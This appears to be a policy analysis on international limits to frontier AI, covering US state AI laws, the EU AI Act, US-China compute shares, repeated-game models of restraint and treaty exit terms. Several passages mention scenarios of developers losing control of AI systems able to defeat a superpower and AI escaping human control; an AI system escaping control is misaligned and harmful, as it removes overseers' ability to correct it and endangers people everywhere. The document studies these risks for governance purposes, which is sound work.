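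An attempt in Congress to freeze state AI regulation for ten years failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president cannot override a state law by executive order alone.

At the end of September 2026, Duball still described Congress as deadlocked over AI legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that advances in technology had made an earlier task force's proposals obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". New York opened registration for developers in November.

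Trump's opposition to federal AI rules may be helping state AI laws survive. A bill to pre-empt those laws would normally need 60 votes in the Senate, and Democrats would probably demand strong federal rules in return for their support. If the two parties made that bargain, the federal rules might be stricter than the state laws they replaced, but a later Congress could remove them all with a single vote.

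Changing the EU AI Act requires a proposal from the European Commission, a majority in the European Parliament, and the support of at least 15 of the 27 national governments, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Delaying any of its rules requires the same process. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, so the EU can reconsider its commitments too. The United States has no vote in this process, but it can threaten tariffs, and the Commission could respond by enforcing the Act less strictly without amending it.

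### Can state laws keep a national promise alive?

American states have tried before to keep a national promise that the federal government abandoned. When Trump announced the first US exit from the Paris Agreement in June 2017, the governors of California, New York and Washington formed the United States Climate Alliance and promised to pursue the American target in their own states. About two dozen governors eventually joined. California had already written its own emissions target into state law, so the exit did not affect that target.

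The federal government sued California in 2019 for linking its carbon market with Quebec's, arguing that the state was interfering in foreign policy, and lost in 2020. But in 2025 Congress and Trump cancelled California's permission to set stricter emission rules for cars, one of the state's main ways of reaching its emissions target.

State AI laws can probably achieve more than state climate targets, because greenhouse gases come from every state, while at least five of the six companies that signed the White House accord have their headquarters in California. Any government can read the frameworks they publish there, which preserves part of the transparency that countries called for at Bletchley. California's SB 53 also covers models that a developer uses only internally, while the EU AI Act mostly applies once a company puts a model on the European market.

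But the state laws offer little that another country would want in exchange for limiting its own companies. They require developers to describe how they handle risk, but set no common limit on acceptable risk. The US Constitution also forbids states from making treaties, so California could not promise China that American developers would slow down, or respond to a Chinese warning on behalf of the United States.

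## Would one country's exit undo a limit on frontier AI?

An American exit would do little damage to shared safety tests, but it could quickly end a joint limit on training more powerful models. No international agreement yet contains such a limit, so the second claim rests on theory and on estimates of which countries could break one.

### Benefits that members can keep to themselves

The CPTPP showed that members of a trade agreement can keep most of its benefits among themselves. They can also punish a member that cheats by withdrawing trade concessions from that country alone.

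A public good is "nonrival", meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for others, and typically "nonexcludable", meaning that nobody can stop others from enjoying it. A lighthouse is the classic example, as Whiteside (2009) explains in a review of *Why Cooperate?*, a 2007 book by the economist Scott Barrett. Barrett sorts global public goods by whose efforts they depend on. The table applies his categories to AI.

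| Kind of good | What the result depends on | Possible AI example | Effect of one exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The most successful country | A reliable way to detect deception by a model | None, unless the departing country would have found it |
| Aggregate effort | Everyone's combined contributions | A pool of incident reports | The pool loses that country's reports |
| Weakest link | The country that does least | Protecting dangerous models from theft | Can undo everyone else's work |
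| Mutual restraint | Countries refraining from something | Not training models beyond an agreed level of capability | Severe if the departing country can build such models |
| Coordination | Countries following the same standard | A common test procedure | Small, and the departing country loses compatibility |

If the United States left the network of AI testing institutes, the other members would keep the methods they had developed together. They might lose access to unreleased American models, and a pool of incident reports would shrink considerably because many leading developers are American. But a British warning about a flaw in one model would still be just as useful.

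A limit on dangerous AI development depends on restraint by every country able to build a powerful system, because one reckless developer that loses control of such a system could harm people in all the countries that kept their promise. A country that can't build one, such as Uruguay, could leave without weakening the limit.

The incentives for limiting development also differ from those for adopting safe practices. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a game-theory benchmark for AI safety, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual cooperation. It classifies the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, in which each side does best by cooperating as long as the others do. A treaty could contain both kinds of promise, and one country's exit might end the limit on development but leave the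 testing arrangements in place.

### Who has the computing power?

Training a frontier model takes a huge number of specialised chips, so computing power is a rough guide to who could break a limit. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

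If a treaty copied the TPP's 85 percent threshold but weighted countries by computing power instead of GDP, a country could block it alone only if its share exceeded 15 percent. Of the United States and China, only the United States could do this. Any other country would need more than five sixths of the 18 percent held outside those two.

The treaty could therefore take effect without China if countries with 13 of those 18 percentage points joined the United States. It would then bind almost every country except China, the second most capable. China would get a veto only if the threshold rose above 90 percent. The pivotal-party rule identifies who can keep a treaty from taking effect, but a limit on frontier AI also needs to bind every country that could exceed it.

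China's share is uncertain enough to matter. Epoch AI's older estimate, for May 2025, gave China 15 percent of the world's AI cluster performance and the United States about three quarters, which would put China right at the line. The two estimates measure different things, so they do not show that China's share has fallen. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought China the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. The median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's total. Epoch AI both traced chips leaving legitimate supply chains and studied their resale in China, and the results of the two methods overlapped substantially. If the newer national shares miss most of these chips, China's true share may be closer to 15 percent than to 10.

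Negotiators would also have to decide whether to assign a chip to the country where it is located or the country of the company that owns it. Five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and some of their data centres are abroad.

### How far behind is China?

China is much closer to the United States in models than in chips. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to fourteen months.

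More recent estimates compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. The gap between them is a reasonable stand-in for the national gap because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average lag since January at four months. In October it put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, puts the cyber lag at four to seven months, based on two other Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. That is down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

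The gap in data centres is far wider. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the Chinese site has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s and will reach 141,000 by early 2028. Epoch AI also expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to about 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips.

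An American exit would thus remove the limit on the companies closest to any dangerous threshold. If China left instead, the remaining members would probably have some months before Chinese developers caught up with the American frontier, perhaps longer if the chip shortage slowed them.

### How much risk of reversal can restraint survive?

A country deciding whether to observe a limit on frontier AI has to consider that its partner's next government may abandon the limit. A simple repeated game shows how high this risk can get before the agreement fails.

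Two countries decide each year whether to hold back or race. Each receives a yearly payoff:

- *T* if it races while the other holds back (a payoff here, not a threshold)
- *R* if both hold back
- *P* if both race

In a prisoner's dilemma, a country does best by racing while the other holds back (*T*), next best if both hold back (*R*), worse if both race (*P*), and worst if it holds back alone. If the countries play only once, both race. Barrett (1999) wrote that in a single round "decentralization is fatal to the collective good", meaning that cooperation fails when no authority stands above the states.

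When the game repeats, each country can hold back as long as the other does and race permanently once the other defects. Let *d* be the discount factor, the value today of one unit of payoff next year, and let *h* be the chance each year that the other country reverses for domestic reasons, such as an election. Assume that both countries notice a reversal immediately and race from then on.

Let *G* be the total extra value of continued restraint compared with permanent racing. Restraint is worth *R* − *P* more this year. The agreement survives into next year with probability 1 − *h*, and next year's value counts for *d* as much today, so

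*G* = (*R* − *P*) + *d*(1 − *h*)*G*

which gives

*G* = (*R* − *P*) / (1 − *d*(1 − *h*))

A country that defects now gets *T* − *P* more than it would from mutual racing, but only for one year, because the other country then races too. Holding back is at least as good if *G* ≥ *T* − *P*. Substituting for *G* and rearranging gives

*d*(1 − *h*) ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*)

Nobody has measured these payoffs, so the numbers below are purely illustrative. They set *R* at 3, *P* at 1 and *d* at 0.9.

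| Payoff for racing alone (*T*) | (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*) | Highest yearly chance of reversal that restraint survives |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.14 |

Restraint can last even with a very unreliable partner if the prize for defecting is modest, but doubling the prize cuts the tolerable risk by more than two thirds. If half of American presidential elections put the other party in power and each such change ended the commitment, the risk, spread evenly over the years, would be about 16 percent a year. That is well below the tolerable level when *T* is 5 but slightly above it when *T* is 10.

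In each country's calculation, *h* is the chance that the *other* country reverses. American instability therefore weakens China's reason to hold back, and uncertainty about Xi's successor weakens America's. So an agreement could collapse before either government changed its policy. Because elections fall on known dates, the temptation to defect would be strongest shortly before one.

### Hidden cheating, more countries and changing payoffs

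The calculation depends on each country quickly noticing when the other cheats. Anthropic has said that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that the incentive to cheat quietly is "enormous", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. If a country can cheat for *k* years before the other notices, the left side of the condition becomes [*d*(1 − *h*)]ᵏ.

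With two years of hidden cheating, the tolerable chance of reversal falls from 0.44 to 0.21 when *T* is 5, and from 0.14 to 0.02 when *T* is 10. With three years of hidden cheating and the larger prize, restraint fails even if the partner is certain never to reverse. Better detection could therefore help an agreement as much as a more reliable partner would.

Large sites are hard to hide. Satellite images of spinning cooling fans and parked cars helped Epoch AI work out when buildings at Horinger began operating. But a photograph of a data centre cannot show whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. In *The Manhattan Trap*, however, Katzke and Futerman (2024) expect a project to build superintelligence to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, and they think inspections have historically worked when such a distinction was easy to make. An easy distinction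 seems doubtful while the leading companies use similar chips to train models and to sell access to them.

Modeling only two players is a fair simplification for now, because the United States and China together have about 82 percent of the computing power. If five countries could each break the limit, and any one reversal ended it for everyone, each country would have to worry about four others, and the tolerable yearly chance of reversal per country would fall to about 0.14 when *T* is 5 and 0.04 when *T* is 10. Retaliation would also be harder to target than in trade, because racing in response to one country's cheating would endanger every country that had complied.

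The payoffs will also change. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that what matters is how the gap between American and Chinese models would change if the United States slowed down. Some of China's progress comes from American sources, including smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). If American progress slowed, China would have less to copy, so it might gain less by racing alone than the current gap suggests.

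AI that speeds up AI research could push the payoffs the other way by turning a short lead into a lasting one. Anthropic's Dario Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. If both governments expect *T* to keep rising, each may expect the other to defect eventually and decide to defect first.

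### Is the race worth winning?

The prisoner's dilemma assumes that racing alone is better than mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman reject this, at least for superintelligence. They accept the main argument for racing, that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, but argue that this advantage is what makes the race so dangerous.

A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack the data centres before the project was finished. If the developer lost control of a system able to defeat a superpower, the system could destroy the developer too. Even if the developer kept control, whoever commanded the system might escape all democratic checks at home. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", in which they prefer mutual restraint and race only if they expect others to. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that a country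 has no decisive advantage unless people still control its most powerful systems.

If *T* is lower than *R*, the right side of the condition is negative, and neither country gains by breaking an agreement that the other is keeping. But either may still race out of fear that the other will. Suppose that racing alone is worth 2, holding back alone is worth 0, and the other payoffs are as before. Then, in any single year, holding back is the better choice only if the other country is at least 50 percent likely to hold back too.

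The leader may have especially little to lose from restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) modelled two states that either pause or race towards superintelligence, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe from racing. In some cases the leader pauses even though the laggard races, because it fears a catastrophe and is still likely to win. In those cases, China's exit would not end American restraint. But when the two states are nearly level and care more about falling behind than about catastrophe, the only stable outcome is a race. America's lead of four to seven months in models may not reassure its president, though its much larger lead in chips might help.

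The result depends heavily on the assumed risk of catastrophe. In a simplified version, a state gains nothing by pausing and wins the race unless there is a catastrophe. At a 15 percent risk, it should pause only if it considers a catastrophe at least 5.7 times as bad as winning is good. At a 1 percent risk, it would have to consider a catastrophe at least 99 times as bad. Roussel and colleagues took their 15 percent from surveys of AI researchers, whose estimates vary widely. Two of the team also work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

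Those who think a country must keep racing reply that military defeat is the more immediate danger. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Under this definition, a country that pauses alone becomes less secure, so every country chooses less safety than would be best for the world. This result follows almost directly from the definition, which has no term for a catastrophe. The model is a good description of how a government behaves if it worries mainly about its rival, but it is not evidence that the rival should be the government's main worry.

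Amodei takes a position between the two. He argued in September that coordinated slowing could give developers an extra year or two for safety work without the United States losing its lead. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a halt "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He wants to keep export controls on China while seeking an agreement with it. Anthropic likewise argues that democracies must lead in AI and should not squander their advantage in computing power. The company would profit from staying ahead, although it would also give something up by slowing down.

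If China withdrew from a limit on frontier AI and the United States kept to it, the American lead in AI might last long enough to fix a known safety problem, but not long enough for an open-ended pause.

How governments respond to an exit will depend on how dangerous they believe the race is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. It also expects racing to promote secrecy and make US-Chinese safety research harder, which would leave officials with less evidence about the danger. Shared tests and incident reports could supply some of that evidence, and they would be easier to maintain after an exit than the limit itself.

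## Which treaty terms make reversal rarer or less harmful?

Negotiators cannot stop a later government from changing its mind, but they can make it wait before it leaves and make it easier for the other countries to carry on. In a treaty limiting frontier AI, a powerful government would often be least willing to accept the terms that best protect the other members.

### Getting a treaty started

The Kyoto Protocol was able to take effect without the United States because its entry-into-force threshold was fairly low, while the test-ban treaty is still not in force because 44 listed countries must all ratify it first. However, a low threshold means early members take on duties before they know whether their main rivals will join.

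A treaty normally continues when a member leaves. But if a treaty needed a named country's ratification to take effect and that country later withdraws, the treaty probably ends, according to a legal commentary cited in Helfer's *Terminating Treaties* (2012). If negotiators required the United States and China to ratify an AI treaty before it took effect, they would therefore need to state whether it would continue if either country withdrew.

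Governments could also write two treaties, one on shared testing and incident reports that took effect with few members, and another on training limits that took effect only if both countries joined. They did something similar to protect the ozone layer, agreeing on research in the Vienna Convention of 1985 and adding binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that no country has left either treaty. However, two years would be a long time to wait for binding limits on AI.

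Provisional application lets countries carry out all or part of a treaty before it enters into force. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main set of world trade rules at the time, operated this way from 1948 until the World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced it in the 1990s. Governments applied many of its rules only as far as their existing laws allowed, which spared them difficult votes at home. The European Union and Canada have provisionally applied most of their trade agreement since 2017 without waiting for every EU country to ratify it.

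Provisional application is weak because a country can usually end it just by announcing that it will not join the treaty. It can still have serious consequences. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects investment in energy, in 1994 but never ratified it. Arbitrators nevertheless held that Russia had been applying the treaty provisionally, and in 2014 they ordered it to pay former shareholders of the oil company Yukos about $50 billion. The case may make governments wary of provisional duties that outsiders can enforce. For AI, incident reporting would be a safer duty to apply provisionally first, since officials can often send reports without a new law.

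### Notice periods

According to Helfer, the most common notice periods for withdrawal are six and twelve months. Some treaties also bar parties from giving notice for an initial period, which was three years under both the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement.

A notice period for withdrawal gives the other members time to prepare. In the repeated game described earlier, a country gains by defecting because it races while the other still holds back. If a departing country kept to the limits until its notice ran out, both could start racing on the same day, so leaving openly would bring no head start.

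The departing government may also change its mind and cancel its notice at any time before the exit takes effect. The Gambia and South Africa did this after announcing they would leave the International Criminal Court. North Korea cancelled its first withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, but announced another in 2003 and later tested nuclear weapons.

A one-year notice period does little to protect a treaty from a new American president, who could give notice on inauguration day and leave the treaty with three years of the term left. Only a period of about four years would guarantee a presidential election before the exit took effect. The Paris Agreement's waiting and notice periods added up to about four years, but only for the first American exit.

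A government can also ignore the notice period. In 2005 the United States announced its immediate withdrawal from a protocol on consular disputes that had no exit clause, although the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires twelve months' notice in such cases.

The best-known data on exit clauses come from *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010), which uses a random sample of 142 treaties, most of them between two countries. About 60 percent had an exit clause. Human rights agreements almost always had one, but more than half of the security agreements did not. Notice periods tended to be longer where members had a stronger incentive to cheat. By that pattern, a limit on AI training should have a long notice period.

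### Reasons for leaving and duties that remain

Arms control treaties often allow a country to leave only if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The country usually decides for itself whether this has happened. George W. Bush cited the threat from terrorists and rogue states when he left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and no outside body had to agree. Such a clause at most makes a government explain its decision, but that may still help a little, since Galbraith (2018) observed that American exits from important agreements were legally easy but politically difficult.

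Other treaties delay a country from leaving when that would do the most harm. Under the Geneva Conventions, which protect victims of war, a country that gives notice of withdrawal during a conflict remains bound until peace returns. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has a similar rule, but no nuclear-armed country has joined it.

Negotiators can also leave out an exit clause. The main UN treaty on civil and political rights has none, and North Korea tried to leave it in 1997. The UN Secretary-General held that withdrawal required the consent of all the other parties, and North Korea appears to have accepted this. It later submitted an overdue report and took part in the review of that report. North Korea stayed in the treaty, though few people would argue that it respects the rights the treaty protects.

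Some treaty duties continue after a country leaves. Investment treaties commonly include clauses that protect existing foreign investments for another ten to twenty years. *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (Helfer, 2019) notes that investors have continued to bring claims against Venezuela since it left the main convention on investment arbitration. These clauses are effective because a company can bring a case itself and collect money if it wins.

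An AI treaty could likewise require former members to keep other countries' technical secrets and continue protecting dangerous models from theft. But no private company would have a comparable reason to enforce those duties, so other governments would have to.

### Expiry and renewal

A government that dislikes a fixed-term treaty may wait for it to expire rather than withdraw. Governments may also promise more if the promise is temporary. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, found that governments choose fixed terms more often when the future is uncertain. Two thirds of the 146 treaties in that study had a fixed term, including nearly 80 percent of the economic agreements.

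Renewal has worked better for some treaties than for others. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. New START limited American and Russian nuclear weapons. The two countries renewed it for five years, two days before it was due to expire. Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has now lapsed.

Finke warns that if limits on AI had an expiry date, developers who expected them to end could prepare in advance for a burst of training, and all interested parties would lobby around that date.

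### Laws passed alongside a treaty

A country can require its legislature to approve an exit. In 2017 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the government needed an act of Parliament before it could begin leaving the European Union. A South African court ruled similarly that year on leaving the International Criminal Court. South Africa cancelled its notice, but the UK Parliament passed the act within weeks and the UK later left. A required vote protects a treaty only if the legislature wants to keep it. In the United States, it is unclear whether Congress can impose this requirement at all, as the dispute over the law on leaving NATO shows.

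For AI, putting the limit itself into national law would be more useful. A president could leave the treaty, but American companies would still have to obey the limit until Congress repealed it. Congress would need to write the law so that it did not lapse with the treaty. A law in Nauru may have outlasted an agreement in this way. It allowed appeals to Australia's highest court under a 1976 agreement, and one legal scholar argued that it remained in force after Nauru's government ended the agreement.

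The cost is that a government needs the votes first, and the Obama administration couldn't get them for the TPP.

### Two proposals for limiting AI

In November 2025 four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that many. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

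An executive council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the treaty by consensus. The treaty would have no end date, and Scher and colleagues think the halt might need to last for decades. A country could leave on 12 months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. During those months it would have to help the others make sure it could not build dangerous AI afterwards. It would either place its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment under council-approved control or disable them permanently.

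Even then, the other members could act against a former member if they had credible evidence it was working towards superintelligence. They would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the duties during withdrawal go beyond those they readily found in past treaties. They also mention stronger options, such as letting the United States and China install switches to permanently shut down each other's chips.

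These terms would be weakest against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. Because the council decides by consensus, either could presumably block decisions about its own chips until its withdrawal notice expired. An attack on either country's data centres could start a war between nuclear powers. The draft's closing articles also set no threshold for entry into force, so by default any negotiating state could keep the treaty from taking effect by withholding its consent.

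Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, starts from a similar limit on computing power but assumes that governments will want an easier way out. The paper reviews treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None sets out criteria for ending the treaty once it has achieved its purpose.

Finke recommends that the limits last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them, covering AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limits by two years or let them end. A member could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, on four months' notice.

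The four months are based on how fast an outsider might catch up. Finke imagines that a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. The members would want to be free of the limit by the time the data centre was finished, so that they could stay ahead. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months, but builders have completed one frontier facility in about four, and Finke uses the shorter time. If no outsider could realistically build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

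A four-month notice period is short by past standards. Finke places it at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in Koremenos and Nau's data, probably those in their sample that had an exit clause, so roughly seven in ten have a longer period. Four months makes sense as protection against an outsider, but it does less to protect members from one another. The United States already has the data centres, so it would not need to build anything after leaving.

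| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |
| Notice period | 12 months | 4 months |
| Grounds for leaving | Extraordinary events | Extraordinary events |
| Duties when leaving | Give up or disable large chip clusters | None proposed |
| If members cannot agree on what comes next | The limits continue | The limits end |

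The last row of the table may matter most. Under Finke's plan, a member could end the limits by refusing to agree to anything, much as opponents of the TPP only had to keep it from a vote. Any five-year term includes a US presidential election, so a new president could end the limits this way without giving notice. Finke suggests that a chosen group of members could make the decision instead, which would leave fewer countries with a veto. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the United States or China could veto any relaxation of the limits. That protects the limits from a change of government but could also preserve them after they stopped being useful.

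### What verification adds

A notice period does little good if the other members cannot tell whether the departing country is still keeping its promises. Scher and colleagues propose tracking chips from the factory to the data centre, giving inspectors access to monitored sites and protecting whistleblowers. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of the council ordering an inspection, up to 20 times a year. But the council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. Each would then have to rely on its own intelligence agencies to monitor the other, whose satellites can detect a large data centre's heat and power lines.

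The time a warning gives depends on how many chips the country has. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Running at half that speed, 16 of them would need about four years to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations, so a small hidden cluster is not much of a threat. Huawei's site at Horinger, with the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, would reach the limit in about seven hours. It could finish a run a hundred times larger in a month.

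If a country expelled its inspectors and started training, other governments might have only weeks to respond. This is the best argument for making a country give up its chips before it leaves. Scher and colleagues accept that a country with chips could break out quickly, but they estimate that rebuilding might take a decade or more if governments decommissioned the existing chips and the factories that make them.

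The other governments also need a response that works. They could resume their own training, impose sanctions or offer the departing government a better deal. Detection alone did not save the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which the United States left after accusing Russia of cheating.

### Terms that keep members in may keep others out

A government may not join a treaty that it expects to have trouble leaving. But strict exit terms also bind its rivals, which makes the treaty more valuable. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) examines this question in 619 environmental agreements.

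About a third of the 619 agreements required exactly 12 months' notice, and only 2 percent, or about a dozen, required more. Between 2004 and 2014, the odds that a country would sign were about eight to eleven times as high for the agreements with the longest notice periods as for those with 12 months, after adjusting for other differences. Long notice periods do not seem to have deterred countries from signing in that decade. But this result is based on few agreements, and in the decade before, countries were less likely to sign those with the longest notice periods.

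Tough enforcement was a bigger deterrent. The odds of signing were about 85 percent lower for agreements that allowed members to punish non-compliance, for example with sanctions. Countries also preferred terms they knew. A country that had already signed four agreements with the same type of notice period had about twice the odds of signing another as a country that had signed one. Most governments would be familiar with Scher and colleagues' year of notice, but not with surrendering chips under threat of attack.

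Protection against withdrawal may also be unnecessary for most treaties. According to Helfer, only 191 of the 5,416 multilateral agreements registered with the UN between 1945 and 2004 had lost a member through withdrawal. An agreement to slow frontier AI would probably have a higher risk of withdrawal than average, for the same reasons that made the Paris Agreement so contentious in the United States.

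An escape clause lets a country suspend a promise for a while without leaving the treaty, if it accepts a penalty agreed in advance. Under world trade rules, for instance, a government can temporarily protect an industry from a surge in imports. *The optimal design of international trade institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models governments that set trade barriers year after year without knowing how much political pressure they will face next. It concludes that escape clauses make agreements easier to reach and more durable.

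The sacrifice required to use the escape clause has to be neither too small nor too large, as a simplified model shows. Let *b* be what a government gains this year by breaking its promise, *G* what keeping the agreement in force is worth to it, and *c* the sacrifice required to use the clause. Without a clause, the government breaks the agreement whenever *b* > *G*. With one, it uses the clause and stays in the agreement whenever *b* > *c*, provided that *c* < *G*.

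Suppose *G* is 5, and *b* is usually 1 but rises to 8 in one year out of ten. Without an escape clause, the agreement lasts ten years on average before a bad year ends it. With an escape clause and *c* at 3, the government keeps its promise in ordinary years, uses the clause in bad ones and never leaves. If *c* were 0.5, it would use the clause every year, and if *c* were 6, it would leave in a bad year instead of using the clause.

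The evidence supports the first half of the theory, that flexibility helps countries agree. Kucik and Reinhardt's *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?* (2008) examined anti-dumping laws, which let a country raise tariffs on imports sold at unfairly low prices. Countries able to use this flexibility were more likely to join the WTO and accepted tighter limits on their tariffs. These countries may already have been keener on trade, which is hard to rule out completely. In Peacock and colleagues' data, each additional point on a flexibility scale from 0 to 3 roughly doubled the odds of signing. Neither result shows that flexible agreements last longer.

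Escape clauses are less suitable for limits on AI training than for tariff commitments, because a government can remove a temporary tariff but cannot make a company forget how to build a more powerful model. Escape clauses would work better for duties that a country can suspend and resume without lasting harm, such as reporting deadlines or routine inspections.

### Would these terms have saved the TPP?

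Most of these terms protect a treaty that has already started, and the TPP never did.

| Term | Effect on the TPP |
|---|---|
| Lower entry-into-force threshold | The other eleven countries could have started without the United States |
| Provisional application | The eleven could have begun some tariff cuts early, but the United States could have stopped taking part at once |
| Longer notice period | None, because the existing six months applied only once the agreement was in force |
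| Limits on grounds for leaving, or duties after exit | None, for the same reason |
| Expiry and renewal | None, because the agreement needed to start before it could expire |
| Domestic law passed alongside | It would have removed the obstacle in Congress, but not Trump's power to refuse the final step |
| Broader escape clauses | Perhaps a few more votes in Congress |
| Verification | None, because the United States announced its exit openly |

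A lower threshold for entry into force is the only change to the terms that would clearly have altered the outcome, but it would have left governments carrying out the agreement without access to the American market. Provisional application would have raised the same objection.

A fallback threshold might have satisfied them. The agreement could have kept the 85 percent rule while every signatory still intended to join, and switched to a simple majority of the remaining signatories once one formally refused. No country would have unexpectedly had to start without the United States. After the American letter of January 2017, the willing countries could have gone ahead as soon as six had ratified, without first negotiating and signing a second treaty. They would probably still have wanted to suspend the provisions the United States had insisted on, but they could have done so after the agreement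 took effect.

Negotiators could put the same fallback in an AI treaty's rules on testing and incident reports, which would still be useful without the United States. The fallback would be much less useful for a limit on training, because the United States would have most of the world's AI computing power and would not be bound by the limit.
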